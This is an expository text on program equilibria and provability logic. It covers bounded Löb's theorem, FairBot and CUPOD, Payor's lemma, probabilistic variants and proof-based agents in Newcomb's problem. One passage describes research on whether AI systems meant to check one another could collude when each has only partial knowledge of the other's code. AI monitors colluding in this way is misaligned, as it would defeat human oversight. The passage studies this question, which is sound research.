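Fast enough means faster than the overheads in the proof. PA can write the number k with about lg k characters, where lg is the base-2 logarithm, so a proof about k contains at least that many. If f(k) were only a tenth of lg k, every proof of p(k) would be too long, so □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) would always be false and PA would prove the hypothesis even for a false statement such as k ≠ k. So f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of lg k, at least when the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length. (Critch and colleagues define the condition with "some" multiple instead of "every", which, taken literally, would allow a limit of a tenth of lg k.) The limits k, √k and (lg k)² all grow fast enough.

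### The cost of proving that a proof exists

Löb's derivation uses internal necessitation, □P → □□P. The version with length limits also needs a bound on the length of a proof of □ₙP, which the proof-expansion function e provides. If P has a proof of n characters, then □ₙP has a proof of at most e(n) characters. The proof of □ₙP verifies the proof of P line by line.

Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is a constant multiple of n, because a computer can check realistic formal proofs in time proportional to their length. Critch allows any increasing computable e, but then requires f to eventually exceed e(c lg k) for every constant c.

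The proof needs three facts, all of which PA can verify:

- If PA has a single proof of φ(k) for all k, then each particular φ(k) has a proof whose length is a constant plus a multiple of lg k. The logarithm is the cost of writing k.
- If P → Q has a proof of a characters and P has one of b characters, then Q has one of a + b characters plus the length of Q, up to a few separating marks.
- ⊢ □⟨n⟩P → □⟨e(n)⟩□⟨n⟩P.

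### Löb's proof with the lengths written in

Critch's proof follows Löb's derivation, with a limit on proof length for each box. Let g(k), to be chosen later, be the length limit for proofs of λ(k), and let h(k) = e(g(k)) be the length limit for proving that such a proof exists. Below, g, h, f, p and λ stand for g(k), h(k), f(k), p(k) and λ(k), and each line holds for all k, or for all k above the bound it mentions.

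1. ⊢ λ ↔ (□⟨g⟩λ → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □⟨a⟩(λ → (□⟨g⟩λ → p)), where a is a constant plus a multiple of lg k. One proof of line 1 covers all k, and a is the cost of applying it to a particular k.
3. ⊢ □⟨g⟩λ → □⟨2a + g⟩(□⟨g⟩λ → p), by distribution. The new last line has at most a characters, because it is part of the sentence in line 2.
4. ⊢ □⟨g⟩λ → □⟨h⟩□⟨g⟩λ, by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □⟨g⟩λ → □⟨3a + g + h⟩p, from lines 3 and 4 by distribution.
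6. ⊢ □⟨g⟩λ → □⟨f⟩p, once k is large enough that 3a + g + h is at most f.
7. ⊢ □⟨f⟩p → p, by hypothesis, for k above k₁.
8. ⊢ □⟨g⟩λ → p, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ⊢ λ, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
10. ⊢ □⟨g⟩λ, once k is large enough that the proof of λ fits into g characters.
11. ⊢ p, from lines 8 and 10.

Line 10 is missing from the tempting argument. Lines 1 to 9 form one finite proof that λ(k) holds for all large k. The length of that proof doesn't depend on k, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k. The proof-length budget g grows faster than lg k, so the whole proof fits within it once k is large enough.

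Line 10 therefore requires the budget g to grow faster than every multiple of lg k, and line 6 requires e(g) to stay below f. The growth condition on f ensures that such a g exists. PA must also be able to prove the inequality in line 6, which is easy when f(k) = k and e is a simple explicit function.

The following numbers are invented, since nobody has worked out the real ones. Let f(k) = k, e(n) = 10n and g(k) = √k. Suppose a = 1,000 + 10 lg k and the proof of λ(k) is 50,000 + 10 lg k characters long.

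| k | g | h | Line 6 needs | Fits into k? | Line 10 needs | Fits into g? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 32 | 320 | 3,652 | no | 50,100 | no |
| 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million | 1,024 | 10,240 | 14,864 | yes | 50,200 | no |
| 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1 trillion | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | 11,538,536 | yes | 50,400 | yes |

With these numbers, both inequalities hold from about k = 2.5 billion. If we take g(k) = k/12 instead and keep the other numbers the same, they hold from about k = 600,000. The threshold from this argument is therefore only an upper bound, and dividing the allowed proof length wastefully can make it much larger.

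The theorem states that there is an ordinary number k̂ for which PA proves ∀k > k̂ p(k), not that PA proves some threshold exists. So k̂ is chosen outside PA, and PA's proof is an ordinary finite string. This answers an objection Stevens (2016) raised in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, that k̂ might not be an ordinary number. PA has unintended interpretations that contain extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest, and if k̂ were one of these, no real program could have so high a limit.

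### FairBotₖ and other fair programs

Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". By definition, FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy if there is a proof of p(k) with at most k characters, so

⊢ ∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k))

This is the hypothesis of the theorem with f(k) = k. PA therefore proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, and both programs cooperate. The tempting argument is correct for very small k. FairBot₁₀, for example, defects because it can't find a proof that its copy cooperates.

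When two programs Aₖ and Bₖ have different texts, let p(k) be "Aₖ and Bₖ both cooperate". Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Adding a line that concludes that the other program cooperates gives each program the proof it is looking for. For large k, the extended proof, including the justification for the new line, still fits within k characters. So □⟨k/2⟩p(k) → p(k) is provable for all large k, and the theorem applies with f(k) = k/2. This is the same Löbian circle as before, with a bound of k/2 to leave room for the extra line.

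If the programs have different limits, one may be unable to find any proof about the other. Suppose Aₘ has a limit of a million characters, while Bₙ has a limit n that is two million digits long. Any sentence about Bₙ has to contain n, so the sentence alone is too long for Aₘ's limit. Critch solves this by letting the limit depend on the length of the opponent's program. For an increasing function G, a program Aₖ is G-fair if PA proves that it cooperates with every opponent whose cooperation with Aₖ has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's program. His second theorem is that if G grows fast enough compared with e, any two G-fair programs cooperate when both limits are above some threshold.

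G-fairness requires only that a program cooperate with opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove. It doesn't restrict how the program is written or when else it cooperates, so CooperateBot is G-fair. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBotₖ gives opponents a reason to be readable, because it defects against a program whose code is too tangled for a short proof of cooperation, even if that program would have cooperated.

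### How large the threshold is, and how long the search takes

The theorem gives no usable value for the threshold. Levine lists finding one as an open problem, which would require fixing a proof system, proving within it the inequality that the theorem needs, and calculating a limit above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. He writes that an explicit polynomial bound would show how much proof length is enough for cooperation, whereas the Löbian argument now shows only that cooperation is possible.

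Duclaux and colleagues have supplied part of this. They prove for a specific version of PA that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough, rather than assuming that the expansion function is linear. This proof takes 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their computer-checked formalization. Their thresholds still exist only in principle. In the invented example above, replacing e(n) = 10n with n¹⁶ would raise the threshold this argument gives to more than 10⁷⁵. The true threshold may be far lower, but nobody has shown that it is.

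Even with a modest threshold, the search would be hopeless if a program went through all strings in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of length ten. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they stop almost at once. This is correct, but the programmer then has to supply a proof that fits the opponent's code, and a proof prepared for one opponent may not fit another. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run such a pair with a cleverer search. The formalization by Duclaux and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it proves what the programs would do without running their searches, which remain impractical.

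### Programs that cooperate unless they prove defection

The trusting program from the contract example is the mirror image of FairBot, since it cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues call the version with limit k CUPODₖ, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent does. Two copies still defect against each other when k is large. Let p(k) be "CUPODₖ defects against CUPODₖ". The definition again gives □ₖp(k) → p(k), so by the parametric theorem each program proves that the other defects, and therefore defects itself.

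The authors draw a lesson for institutions about to become transparent to one another. Two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If so, transparency could end their cooperation, and each should first adopt a policy of cooperating when it can prove that the other will cooperate. The theorem doesn't establish this, because organizations don't search for formal proofs, but it shows that more transparency need not help.

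Several other pairs were harder. In the table below, the cautious program cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. PrudentBotₖ uses the limit k for both its searches.

| Pair | Outcome for large k | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FairBotₖ and FairBotₖ | both cooperate | proved |
| FairBotₖ and the cautious program | both cooperate | proved |
| CUPODₖ and CUPODₖ | both defect | proved |
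| FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ | only CUPODₖ cooperates | proved for one proof system |
| CUPODₖ and the cautious program | any outcome except that only the cautious program cooperates | open |
| PrudentBotₖ and FairBotₖ | both cooperate or both defect | open |
| PrudentBotₖ and PrudentBotₖ | both cooperate or both defect | open |

We can't conclude that FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ make opposite moves just because they look like mirror images. The symmetry isn't exact, because the proof checker doesn't treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike. For instance, if 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection, swapping the two numbers in a proof makes the arithmetic wrong.

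Duclaux and colleagues make the symmetry exact by choosing the proof system. They add two new symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols in a proof then gives another proof of the same length. Suppose that FairBotₖ found a proof that CUPODₖ cooperates with it. The exchanged proof would show that FairBotₖ defects against CUPODₖ. But FairBotₖ would cooperate after finding the original proof, so a sound system can't contain both proofs. FairBotₖ therefore finds no such proof and defects. By the same reasoning, CUPODₖ finds no proof and cooperates. This holds for every k, not only large ones. The argument doesn't carry over directly to a system in which the two moves have unequal roles, because an exchanged proof might be slightly too long.

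Löb's theorem also helped correct a mistake about a program that defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues gave as an easy example that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against everyone. If it is provable that the program defects, then "if it cooperates, its opponent defects" is provable too, because the first half of this conditional is provably false. The program then defects. Its defection therefore follows from the provability of its defection, whatever the opponent does, so by Löb's theorem it defects.

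### Proving that a search fails

The open cases all depend on a statement that is true only because some search fails. Proving that a search for proofs of up to k characters fails can itself take more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. In a sound system, the search therefore fails and the program defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer shows that it does.

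How much longer such proofs have to be is a question about consistency. For each n, PA proves that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of PA's proof of this must be at least some fixed positive power of n. About n characters would be enough if PrudentBotₖ cooperated with FairBotₖ, but as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether they are enough.

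Without limits, PrudentBot solves this problem by using PA+1 to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot. When proof length is limited, the natural substitute for a stronger system is a longer second search. A long enough proof can check every string of k characters and confirm that none proves that DefectBot cooperates. So a PrudentBot with a much larger limit for its second search looks more promising than one with the same limit for both searches, but it would be even slower.

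### Proof-based and simulation-based programs

Programs can also cooperate by simulation, as in the earlier example of a program that cooperates outright one time in a hundred and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, by Oesterheld, shows that such a program cooperates with one that searches for proofs. The argument uses the circle with a single box. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with the simulating program", and let S be "the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, whatever the random choice". FairBot's definition gives □S → F. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so F → S. Together these give □S → S, so PA proves S by Löb's theorem. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

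The note omits limits on proof length for simplicity. But the same two conditionals hold for FairBotₖ with □ₖ in place of □, uniformly in k, so the parametric theorem should give the same result for large k. The simulating program would then have to run FairBotₖ's entire proof search.

The cautious program doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because its opponent provably cooperates whenever the cautious program does. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot one time in a hundred, so PrudentBot can't prove that it always defects against DefectBot. The two programs cooperate if PrudentBot accepts a proof that the simulating program defects against DefectBot at least 99% of the time. Otherwise PrudentBot defects, and the simulating program still cooperates with it one time in a hundred.

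These pairs are also program equilibria if the chance ε of cooperating outright is small enough. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always defects against the simulating program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no better than the 2 points for mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2.

Critch and colleagues also describe a proof-based program that randomizes. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these are 0.8 and 0.81. Löb's theorem can therefore be applied to programs whose moves are uncertain, as long as there is a proof of how likely those moves are.

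### Incomplete knowledge of the opponent

All of these programs read their opponent's full text. Duclaux and colleagues drop this assumption because they want to know whether AI systems meant to check one another could collude, and such systems would seldom see each other's complete code. In their model, a program receives only a probability for each candidate it might be facing. The modified FairBotₖ searches, for each candidate, for a proof that the candidate will cooperate with it. It cooperates if the total probability of the candidates for which it finds a proof reaches some level, such as 0.8. This version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be a candidate for which it found no proof.

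They computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs while varying how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the programs could remove. With a required level of 0.8 and information about how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. Every simulation in which more successful programs became more common reached that equilibrium. With a required level of 0.5, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

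This is some evidence that a good guess about an opponent can replace exact knowledge. But the percentages are for eight particular programs, and the outcomes for two pairs of them depend on the open question about consistency. The percentages are based on the assumption that the proofs in question don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperated fully when they knew a great deal about each other, but there was no longer a single point at which full cooperation began.

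## Payor's lemma, a shorter route to cooperation

Löb's derivation relies on the auxiliary sentence λ and on internal necessitation, ⊢ □P → □□P. James Payor found a related result that needs neither and still proves that a group cooperates. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, published it as Payor's lemma. For any sentence x:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x

The proof takes six lines:

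1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5 by modus ponens.

Line 5 is the antecedent of the hypothesis, so the proof doesn't need a specially constructed sentence. The diagonal lemma may still be needed to show that a suitable x exists, for instance when x describes programs whose definitions refer to each other.

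Kumar (2023) notes in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the lemma holds even in K, the modal logic that has only ordinary logic, necessitation and distribution.

### How the lemma compares with Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem assumes ⊢ □x → x, and Payor's lemma assumes ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. Lines 1 to 4 derive Löb's hypothesis from Payor's. Conversely, if ⊢ □x → x, then the sentence form of Löb's theorem, ⊢ □(□x → x) → □x, gives ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. So in PA the two hypotheses hold for the same sentences. Line 2 and the sentence form also show that □(□x → x) and □x are provably equivalent.

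The lemma therefore gives no result about PA that doesn't already follow from Löb's theorem. Anyone who already has Löb's theorem can end the proof at line 4 by citing it.

Payor's lemma can hold where Löb's theorem fails if the box means something other than standard provability. With Feferman's formula for provability, which lacks only internal necessitation, PA proves ¬□⊥. This is Löb's hypothesis for ⊥, yet PA doesn't prove ⊥ if it is consistent. Payor's hypothesis for ⊥ would be □¬□⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation gives ⊢ □¬□⊥, so PA could prove this hypothesis only by proving ⊥. Without Löb's theorem, Payor's hypothesis is stronger than Löb's, which is why the lemma still holds here.

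Payor's lemma is useless in logics of knowledge, which have □x → x as an axiom for every x. Necessitation then gives □(□x → x), so the lemma's hypothesis, □(□x → x) → x, can be proved only if x can already be proved.

The levels used earlier to explain Löb's theorem show why the lemma needs less than the theorem does. Suppose □(□x → x) → x holds at every level but x fails at some level n. Then □(□x → x) fails at n, so there is a lower level m at which □x holds and x fails. Since x fails at m, the same reasoning gives a still lower level at which x fails. But □x holds at m, so x holds at every level below m, which is a contradiction. A reader of Critch's post gave essentially this argument. The argument takes only two steps down and would work even if the levels went down forever, whereas Löb's theorem requires a lowest level.

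The lemma can also be stated as a single sentence, □(□(□x → x) → x) → □x. The proof of this version does use internal necessitation, because it needs the hypothesis inside two nested boxes.

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that one could prove Löb's theorem without λ, by constructing an entire proof that refers to itself. Payor's lemma doesn't settle the conjecture, because it avoids λ by changing the theorem's hypothesis.

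### A group that checks whether it can trust itself

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each look for proofs in a system of their own that contains PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in these systems, E for A ∧ B ∧ C ("everyone signs"), and □*P for □₁P ∧ □₂P ∧ □₃P ("all three systems prove P"). Critch's theorem assumes these promises:

⊢ □₁(□*E → E) → A

⊢ □₂(□*E → E) → B

⊢ □₃(□*E → E) → C

Ann signs if her system proves the following conditional: if all three systems prove that everyone signs, then everyone signs. Ben and Cara look for the same conditional in their own systems. From these promises it follows that all three sign:

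1. ⊢ □*(□*E → E) → (A ∧ B ∧ C), from the three promises.
2. ⊢ □*(□*E → E) → E, by the definition of E.
3. ⊢ E, by Payor's lemma with □* as the box.

The lemma applies to □* because □* satisfies necessitation and distribution. All three systems prove whatever PA proves, and if all three prove P → Q and P, they all prove Q.

If each system adds only finitely many axioms to PA, □* is also provability in a single system. To get that system, we join each person's extra axioms with "and", join the three resulting sentences with "or", and add the result to PA. For two people who use PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA), the added axiom is ¬□⊥ ∨ □⊥. This is a tautology, so the sentences provable in both systems are exactly the theorems of PA.

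Critch describes the strategy as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it. A group is trustworthy here if □*E → E holds, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The proof of the lemma starts from the fact that a group that verifiably cooperates is verifiably trustworthy, because □*E → E is true whenever the group cooperates. By assumption, a verifiably trustworthy group cooperates. So if the group verifiably cooperates, it cooperates, which means it is trustworthy. This argument proves that the group is trustworthy, so the group is verifiably trustworthy and therefore cooperates.

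Calling this conditional "trustworthy" is generous, because it also holds when no proof of E exists. E doesn't have to be good, either. If x is "everyone defects" and each member defects given a proof of □x → x, the lemma proves that everyone defects. A reader commenting on Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) suggests calling □x → x "hope for x", and adds that acting on such a belief would be harmful fatalism if x is bad.

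Critch puts the saving over earlier proofs of group cooperation at "roughly 3x", comparing about six lines of logic with about eighteen for a proof that first proves Löb's theorem. The figure counts lines in a proof written for people, not characters or the time a program would need to find the proof. The saving largely disappears if the longer proof can cite Löb's theorem instead of proving it.

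A more practical advantage may appear when proofs have a length limit. Suppose the inner box allows proofs of s characters and the outer box proofs of l characters, so that the hypothesis becomes

⊢ □⟨l⟩(□⟨s⟩x → x) → x

Line 2 then requires l to exceed s by enough to turn a proof of x into a proof of □⟨s⟩x → x. Line 5 requires the proof of line 4 to fit into l characters. Neither requirement involves the expansion function e, which entered Critch's bounded theorem through internal necessitation. One fixed pair of limits is not enough, for the same reason as before, so x and the limits must depend on a number k. Critch told a reader that he expected a result with short proofs inside and long proofs outside, but had not yet written out the calculations.

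### Can anyone exploit these agents?

Critch claims that the lemma gives unexploitable agents without Löb's theorem. His three promises don't give that protection, because they state only when each person signs, never when they refuse. CooperateBot keeps such a promise too. To protect Ann, we need the "only if" half as well. Let everyone use PA, and let Ann sign exactly when PA proves the conditional:

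⊢ A ↔ □(□E → E)

Since □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E, we get ⊢ A ↔ □E. Ann therefore signs only if PA proves that everyone signs. If PA is sound, this means she signs only if everyone does, so she is safe. However, this argument uses Löb's theorem.

We can't avoid using it here. Suppose Ben never signs. Then E is equivalent to ⊥, and the conditional Ann tries to prove becomes ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. She refuses to sign only because PA doesn't prove its own consistency. If □ were Feferman's provability formula instead, she would find a proof and sign alone. One reader of Critch's post noticed that such an agent would cooperate if it proved that no argument for cooperation exists, and asked whether this was a feature or a bug. The reader then realised that Löb's theorem rules out such a proof.

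The protection also depends on which systems people use. Suppose Ann uses PA+1, while □₂, the box assigned to Ben, stands for provability in PA. The two systems share only the theorems of PA, so □*⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, so Ann signs even though Ben never does. Ann's more powerful proof system makes her exploitable here, although a more powerful system usually helps a program.

In the comments, Payor gives a different program whose safety doesn't rest on Löb's theorem. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its own provable cooperation would make its opponent cooperate:

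⊢ A ↔ □(□A → B)

1. ⊢ A → □A. A is provably equivalent to a boxed sentence, so internal necessitation applies.
2. ⊢ A → □□A, from line 1 by boxing it and using internal necessitation again.
3. ⊢ A → (□□A → □B), from the definition by distribution.
4. ⊢ A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.

If the program cooperates, PA proves that its opponent does, so no opponent can exploit the program if PA is sound. The converse of line 4 also holds, because ⊢ B → (□A → B), and therefore ⊢ □B → □(□A → B). So ⊢ A ↔ □B, which is the definition of FairBot. A comment on Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) correctly notes that this proof of unexploitability needs internal necessitation, although the lemma doesn't.

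### Payor's own constructions

Even if the program is only FairBot in another form, Payor gives a reason to prefer the new definition. In the discussion of Critch's post, he objects that in a Löbian proof the provability of cooperation is self-fulfilling. He wants programs that reason about how their choice affects the opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. He proposes that a program examine the opponent's reasoning while assuming that the opponent will find that the program cooperates whenever it checks. The program then doesn't have to follow the opponent's reasoning about the program's reasoning any further.

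Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, develops this into five arrangements. The one he calls the cleanest for two agents has these promises:

⊢ □(□A → B) → A, ⊢ □A → B

Ben's promise is the conditional Ann wants proved. Necessitation gives □(□A → B), so Ann signs. Necessitation then gives □A, so Ben signs. The argument doesn't use distribution.

If Ben makes the same kind of promise as Ann, ⊢ □(□B → A) → B, the proof takes one more step. A proof of A extends to a proof of □B → A, so ⊢ □A → □(□B → A), and with Ben's promise this gives ⊢ □A → B. The rest of the proof is the same as before. Payor extends the method to three people by removing one person at a time, but that proof uses internal necessitation again.

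In an earlier arrangement, Ann makes the cautious promise from the contract example, ⊢ A ↔ □(A → B). As before, ⊢ A → □A, so Ben's promise gives ⊢ A → B, and both sign. Payor thinks it a flaw to need the "only if" half of Ann's promise, since it shouldn't matter whether she might also have signed for reasons nobody can verify. However, only the direct proof needs that half. With just the "if" half, □A gives □□A, then □B, then □(A → B) and hence A. So ⊢ □A → A, and both sign by Löb's theorem.

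For larger groups, Payor suggests that everyone rely on one shared process, X:

⊢ X ↔ □(□X → (A ∧ B ∧ C))

Each person signs if X is provable. Together, the three promises give ⊢ □X → (A ∧ B ∧ C), so necessitation gives X and then □X, and everyone signs. This central process is easier to follow than three people checking one another. But Payor warns that it is easier to manipulate if it doesn't check reliably, and he doesn't clearly prefer it.

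After writing these down, he conceded that the mechanism echoes Löb's theorem. He even used it to prove the theorem. Suppose ⊢ □P → P, and let X be a sentence with

⊢ X ↔ □(X → P)

X is equivalent to the boxed sentence □(X → P), so ⊢ X → □X. Combining □X with □(X → P) gives ⊢ X → □P, and the hypothesis then gives ⊢ X → P. Necessitation gives ⊢ □(X → P), so PA proves X and therefore P.

The resemblance to Löb's proof is exact. Löb's sentence satisfies ⊢ λ ↔ (□λ → P), and boxing both sides gives ⊢ □λ ↔ □(□λ → P). So □λ satisfies the equation for X, and because such equations have only one solution up to provable equivalence, X is □λ. Payor wrote in a later note that he thought these constructions were better founded than Löb's approach, but couldn't yet explain why.

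### When belief comes in degrees

The difference matters most for agents that reason under uncertainty. Demski points out that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on which proof system each party uses. If an agent is nearly certain that both PA and PA+1 are sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it reasons in. Yet PrudentBot's cooperation with a FairBot depends on which of the two the FairBot uses, even though the choice makes no difference in a simple Löbian circle. Ideally, agents with degrees of belief could avoid such abrupt changes in behavior.

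Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic beliefs. Here □ᶜx means "x has probability greater than c", for some c between 0 and 1 such as 0.9. Demski calls □x "belief", □x → x "reliability", and □(□x → x), belief in one's own reliability, "trust". When □ means provability, trust implies belief by Löb's theorem. But if you think there is a 1% chance of rain, and know that you think this, you are almost certain of the conditional "if I give rain a probability above 0.9, it will rain", because you know its first half is false. You therefore trust your belief about rain without believing that it will rain.

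Löb's derivation breaks at distribution. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Let P be "the number is at most 92" and Q "the number is from 9 to 92". P is true of 92 tickets, and P → Q fails only for tickets 1 to 8, so both have probability 0.92. But Q has probability 0.84. In general, as Demski shows,

□ᶜ(P → Q) → (□ᶜP → □ᵈQ), where d = 2c − 1

If c is 0.9, d is only 0.8. Line 5 of Löb's derivation combines two uncertain beliefs in this way, and the resulting belief is too weak for the hypothesis □ᶜP → P to apply.

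The proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only once, on a conditional that is itself a theorem, so a weaker rule is enough: if ⊢ P → Q, then ⊢ □ᶜP → □ᶜQ. Hilbert and Bernays had the same rule for provability. The rule is plausible for degrees of belief because a statement is never more probable than something that provably follows from it. Demski assumes this about probabilities, along with the rule that every theorem has probability 1, and the six-line proof still works with □ᶜ in place of □.

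Demski left open whether these assumptions are consistent with the usual laws of probability. Self-referential sentences such as "this sentence has probability below 0.5" might lead to a contradiction. A simple construction shows that the assumptions and laws are consistent. It interprets sentences over the natural numbers in a series of stages, giving each sentence probability 1 if it was true at the previous stage and 0 if it was false. The theorems are the sentences that are true at every stage from some point on. Demski's assumptions then hold and no contradiction is a theorem, while the self-referential sentence alternates between true and false. But every probability in this construction is 0 or 1, so it does not model uncertain belief.

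Kumar tried to give a better one, using a logic of self-referential probability that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012. In that logic, if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Kumar's proof also assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski replied in a comment that this assumption is false, and gave as a counterexample a sentence M equivalent to "M has probability less than 1". If M had a probability below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that statement, and therefore to M, which is a contradiction. M therefore has probability 1, but it is neither true nor provable.

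The objection undermines Kumar's proof, which uses the false assumption to establish necessitation. Reading ⊢ as "has probability 1" would fix that step, but the lemma would then conclude only that x has probability 1. As M shows, this doesn't guarantee that x is true, so agents could be certain of cooperation that never happens. Kumar later added a note saying that the post's framing was somewhat confused, but that he still stood by some of its core intuitions.

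One of those intuitions concerns groups whose members demand different degrees of confidence. Suppose Ann requires a probability above 0.8 that the group is trustworthy, Ben above 0.9 and Cara above 0.95, and trustworthiness is defined with the highest threshold, 0.95. Confidence above 0.95 satisfies all three, so the group theorem follows if the probabilistic lemma holds. A reader proposed a variant in which people are only likely to cooperate when their threshold is met. If each of the three then cooperates with probability above 0.9, all three do so with probability above 0.7. Demski replied that the proof then establishes only that the agents assign this probability to cooperation, so what they actually do depends on how good their estimates are.

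*Payor's Lemma*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, still described the probabilistic extension as a possibility as of its last revision in May 2026. Even an accepted theory of self-referential probability that satisfied the lemma's assumptions would not be enough, because Demski also wants a general method of choosing actions. Critch's agents instead follow a fixed strategy for a game in which "cooperation" already has a meaning. For provability, a method based on Payor's lemma would closely resemble one based on Löb's theorem, because □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent. With degrees of belief, the two are not equivalent, and Demski has not yet found a method that works in that setting.

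## Choosing actions by searching for proofs

FairBot, PrudentBot and Critch's group agents all follow strategies designed for one particular game. A general method would take a description of any situation and work out which action leads to the best outcome. One such method judges each action by what the agent can prove about taking it, rather than by asking what would happen if the agent took it. Löb's theorem explains some of the method's successes and its main failure.

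Suppose the agent is a program and its situation is a second program, which outputs a payoff that depends on the agent's action. The agent has the source code of both. For each action a and each possible payoff u, it searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of "if I do a, I get at least u", where "I" stands for a description of the agent's own program. It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest u.

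The idea grew out of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Dai's agent considers complete plans, each specifying what to do after every possible observation. It calculates each plan's expected payoff by supposing that its own algorithm follows that plan, then picks the plan with the highest. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the proof-based version to Vladimir Slepnev, who was also the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself.

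Nobody has to tell such an agent which parts of its situation depend on its choice. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. PA proves that two programs with the same text make the same move, so PA also proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the agent finds these proofs, it cooperates.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the large box if it predicted one-boxing. In the version considered here, the predictor fills the large box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes.

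Let A be "the agent one-boxes". The large box is full exactly when □A holds, so "if I one-box, I get at least a million" is the sentence A → □A. Suppose the agent one-boxes if PA proves this sentence and otherwise takes both boxes:

⊢ A ↔ □(A → □A)

1. ⊢ □A → (A → □A), by ordinary logic.
2. ⊢ □□A → □(A → □A), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □A → □□A, by internal necessitation.
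4. ⊢ □A → □(A → □A), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □A → A, from line 4 and the agent's rule.
6. ⊢ A, by Löb's theorem.

Necessitation then gives ⊢ □A. The predictor finds its proof and fills the large box, and the agent takes it and gets a million.

There is also a proof without Löb's theorem. A is provably equivalent to a boxed sentence, so ⊢ A → □A, as with Payor's programs in the last section. The agent is looking for a proof of this conditional, so it one-boxes. The proof through Löb's theorem uses only the "if" half of the rule, so it also applies to agents that might one-box for other reasons.

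This agent settles for a million. The general procedure would also consider the best outcome of all, in which it takes both boxes, finds the large one full and gets $1,001,000. A greedier agent therefore looks first for a proof of ¬A → □A ("if I take both, the large box is full") and takes both boxes if it finds one. Failing that, it looks for a proof of A → □A and one-boxes if it finds that. Otherwise it takes both boxes, which always yields at least $1,000:

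⊢ A ↔ ¬□(¬A → □A) ∧ □(A → □A)

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(¬A → □A) | true | true | false | false |
| □(A → □A) | true | true | true | false |
| A | false | false | true | false |
| □A | true | false | false | false |

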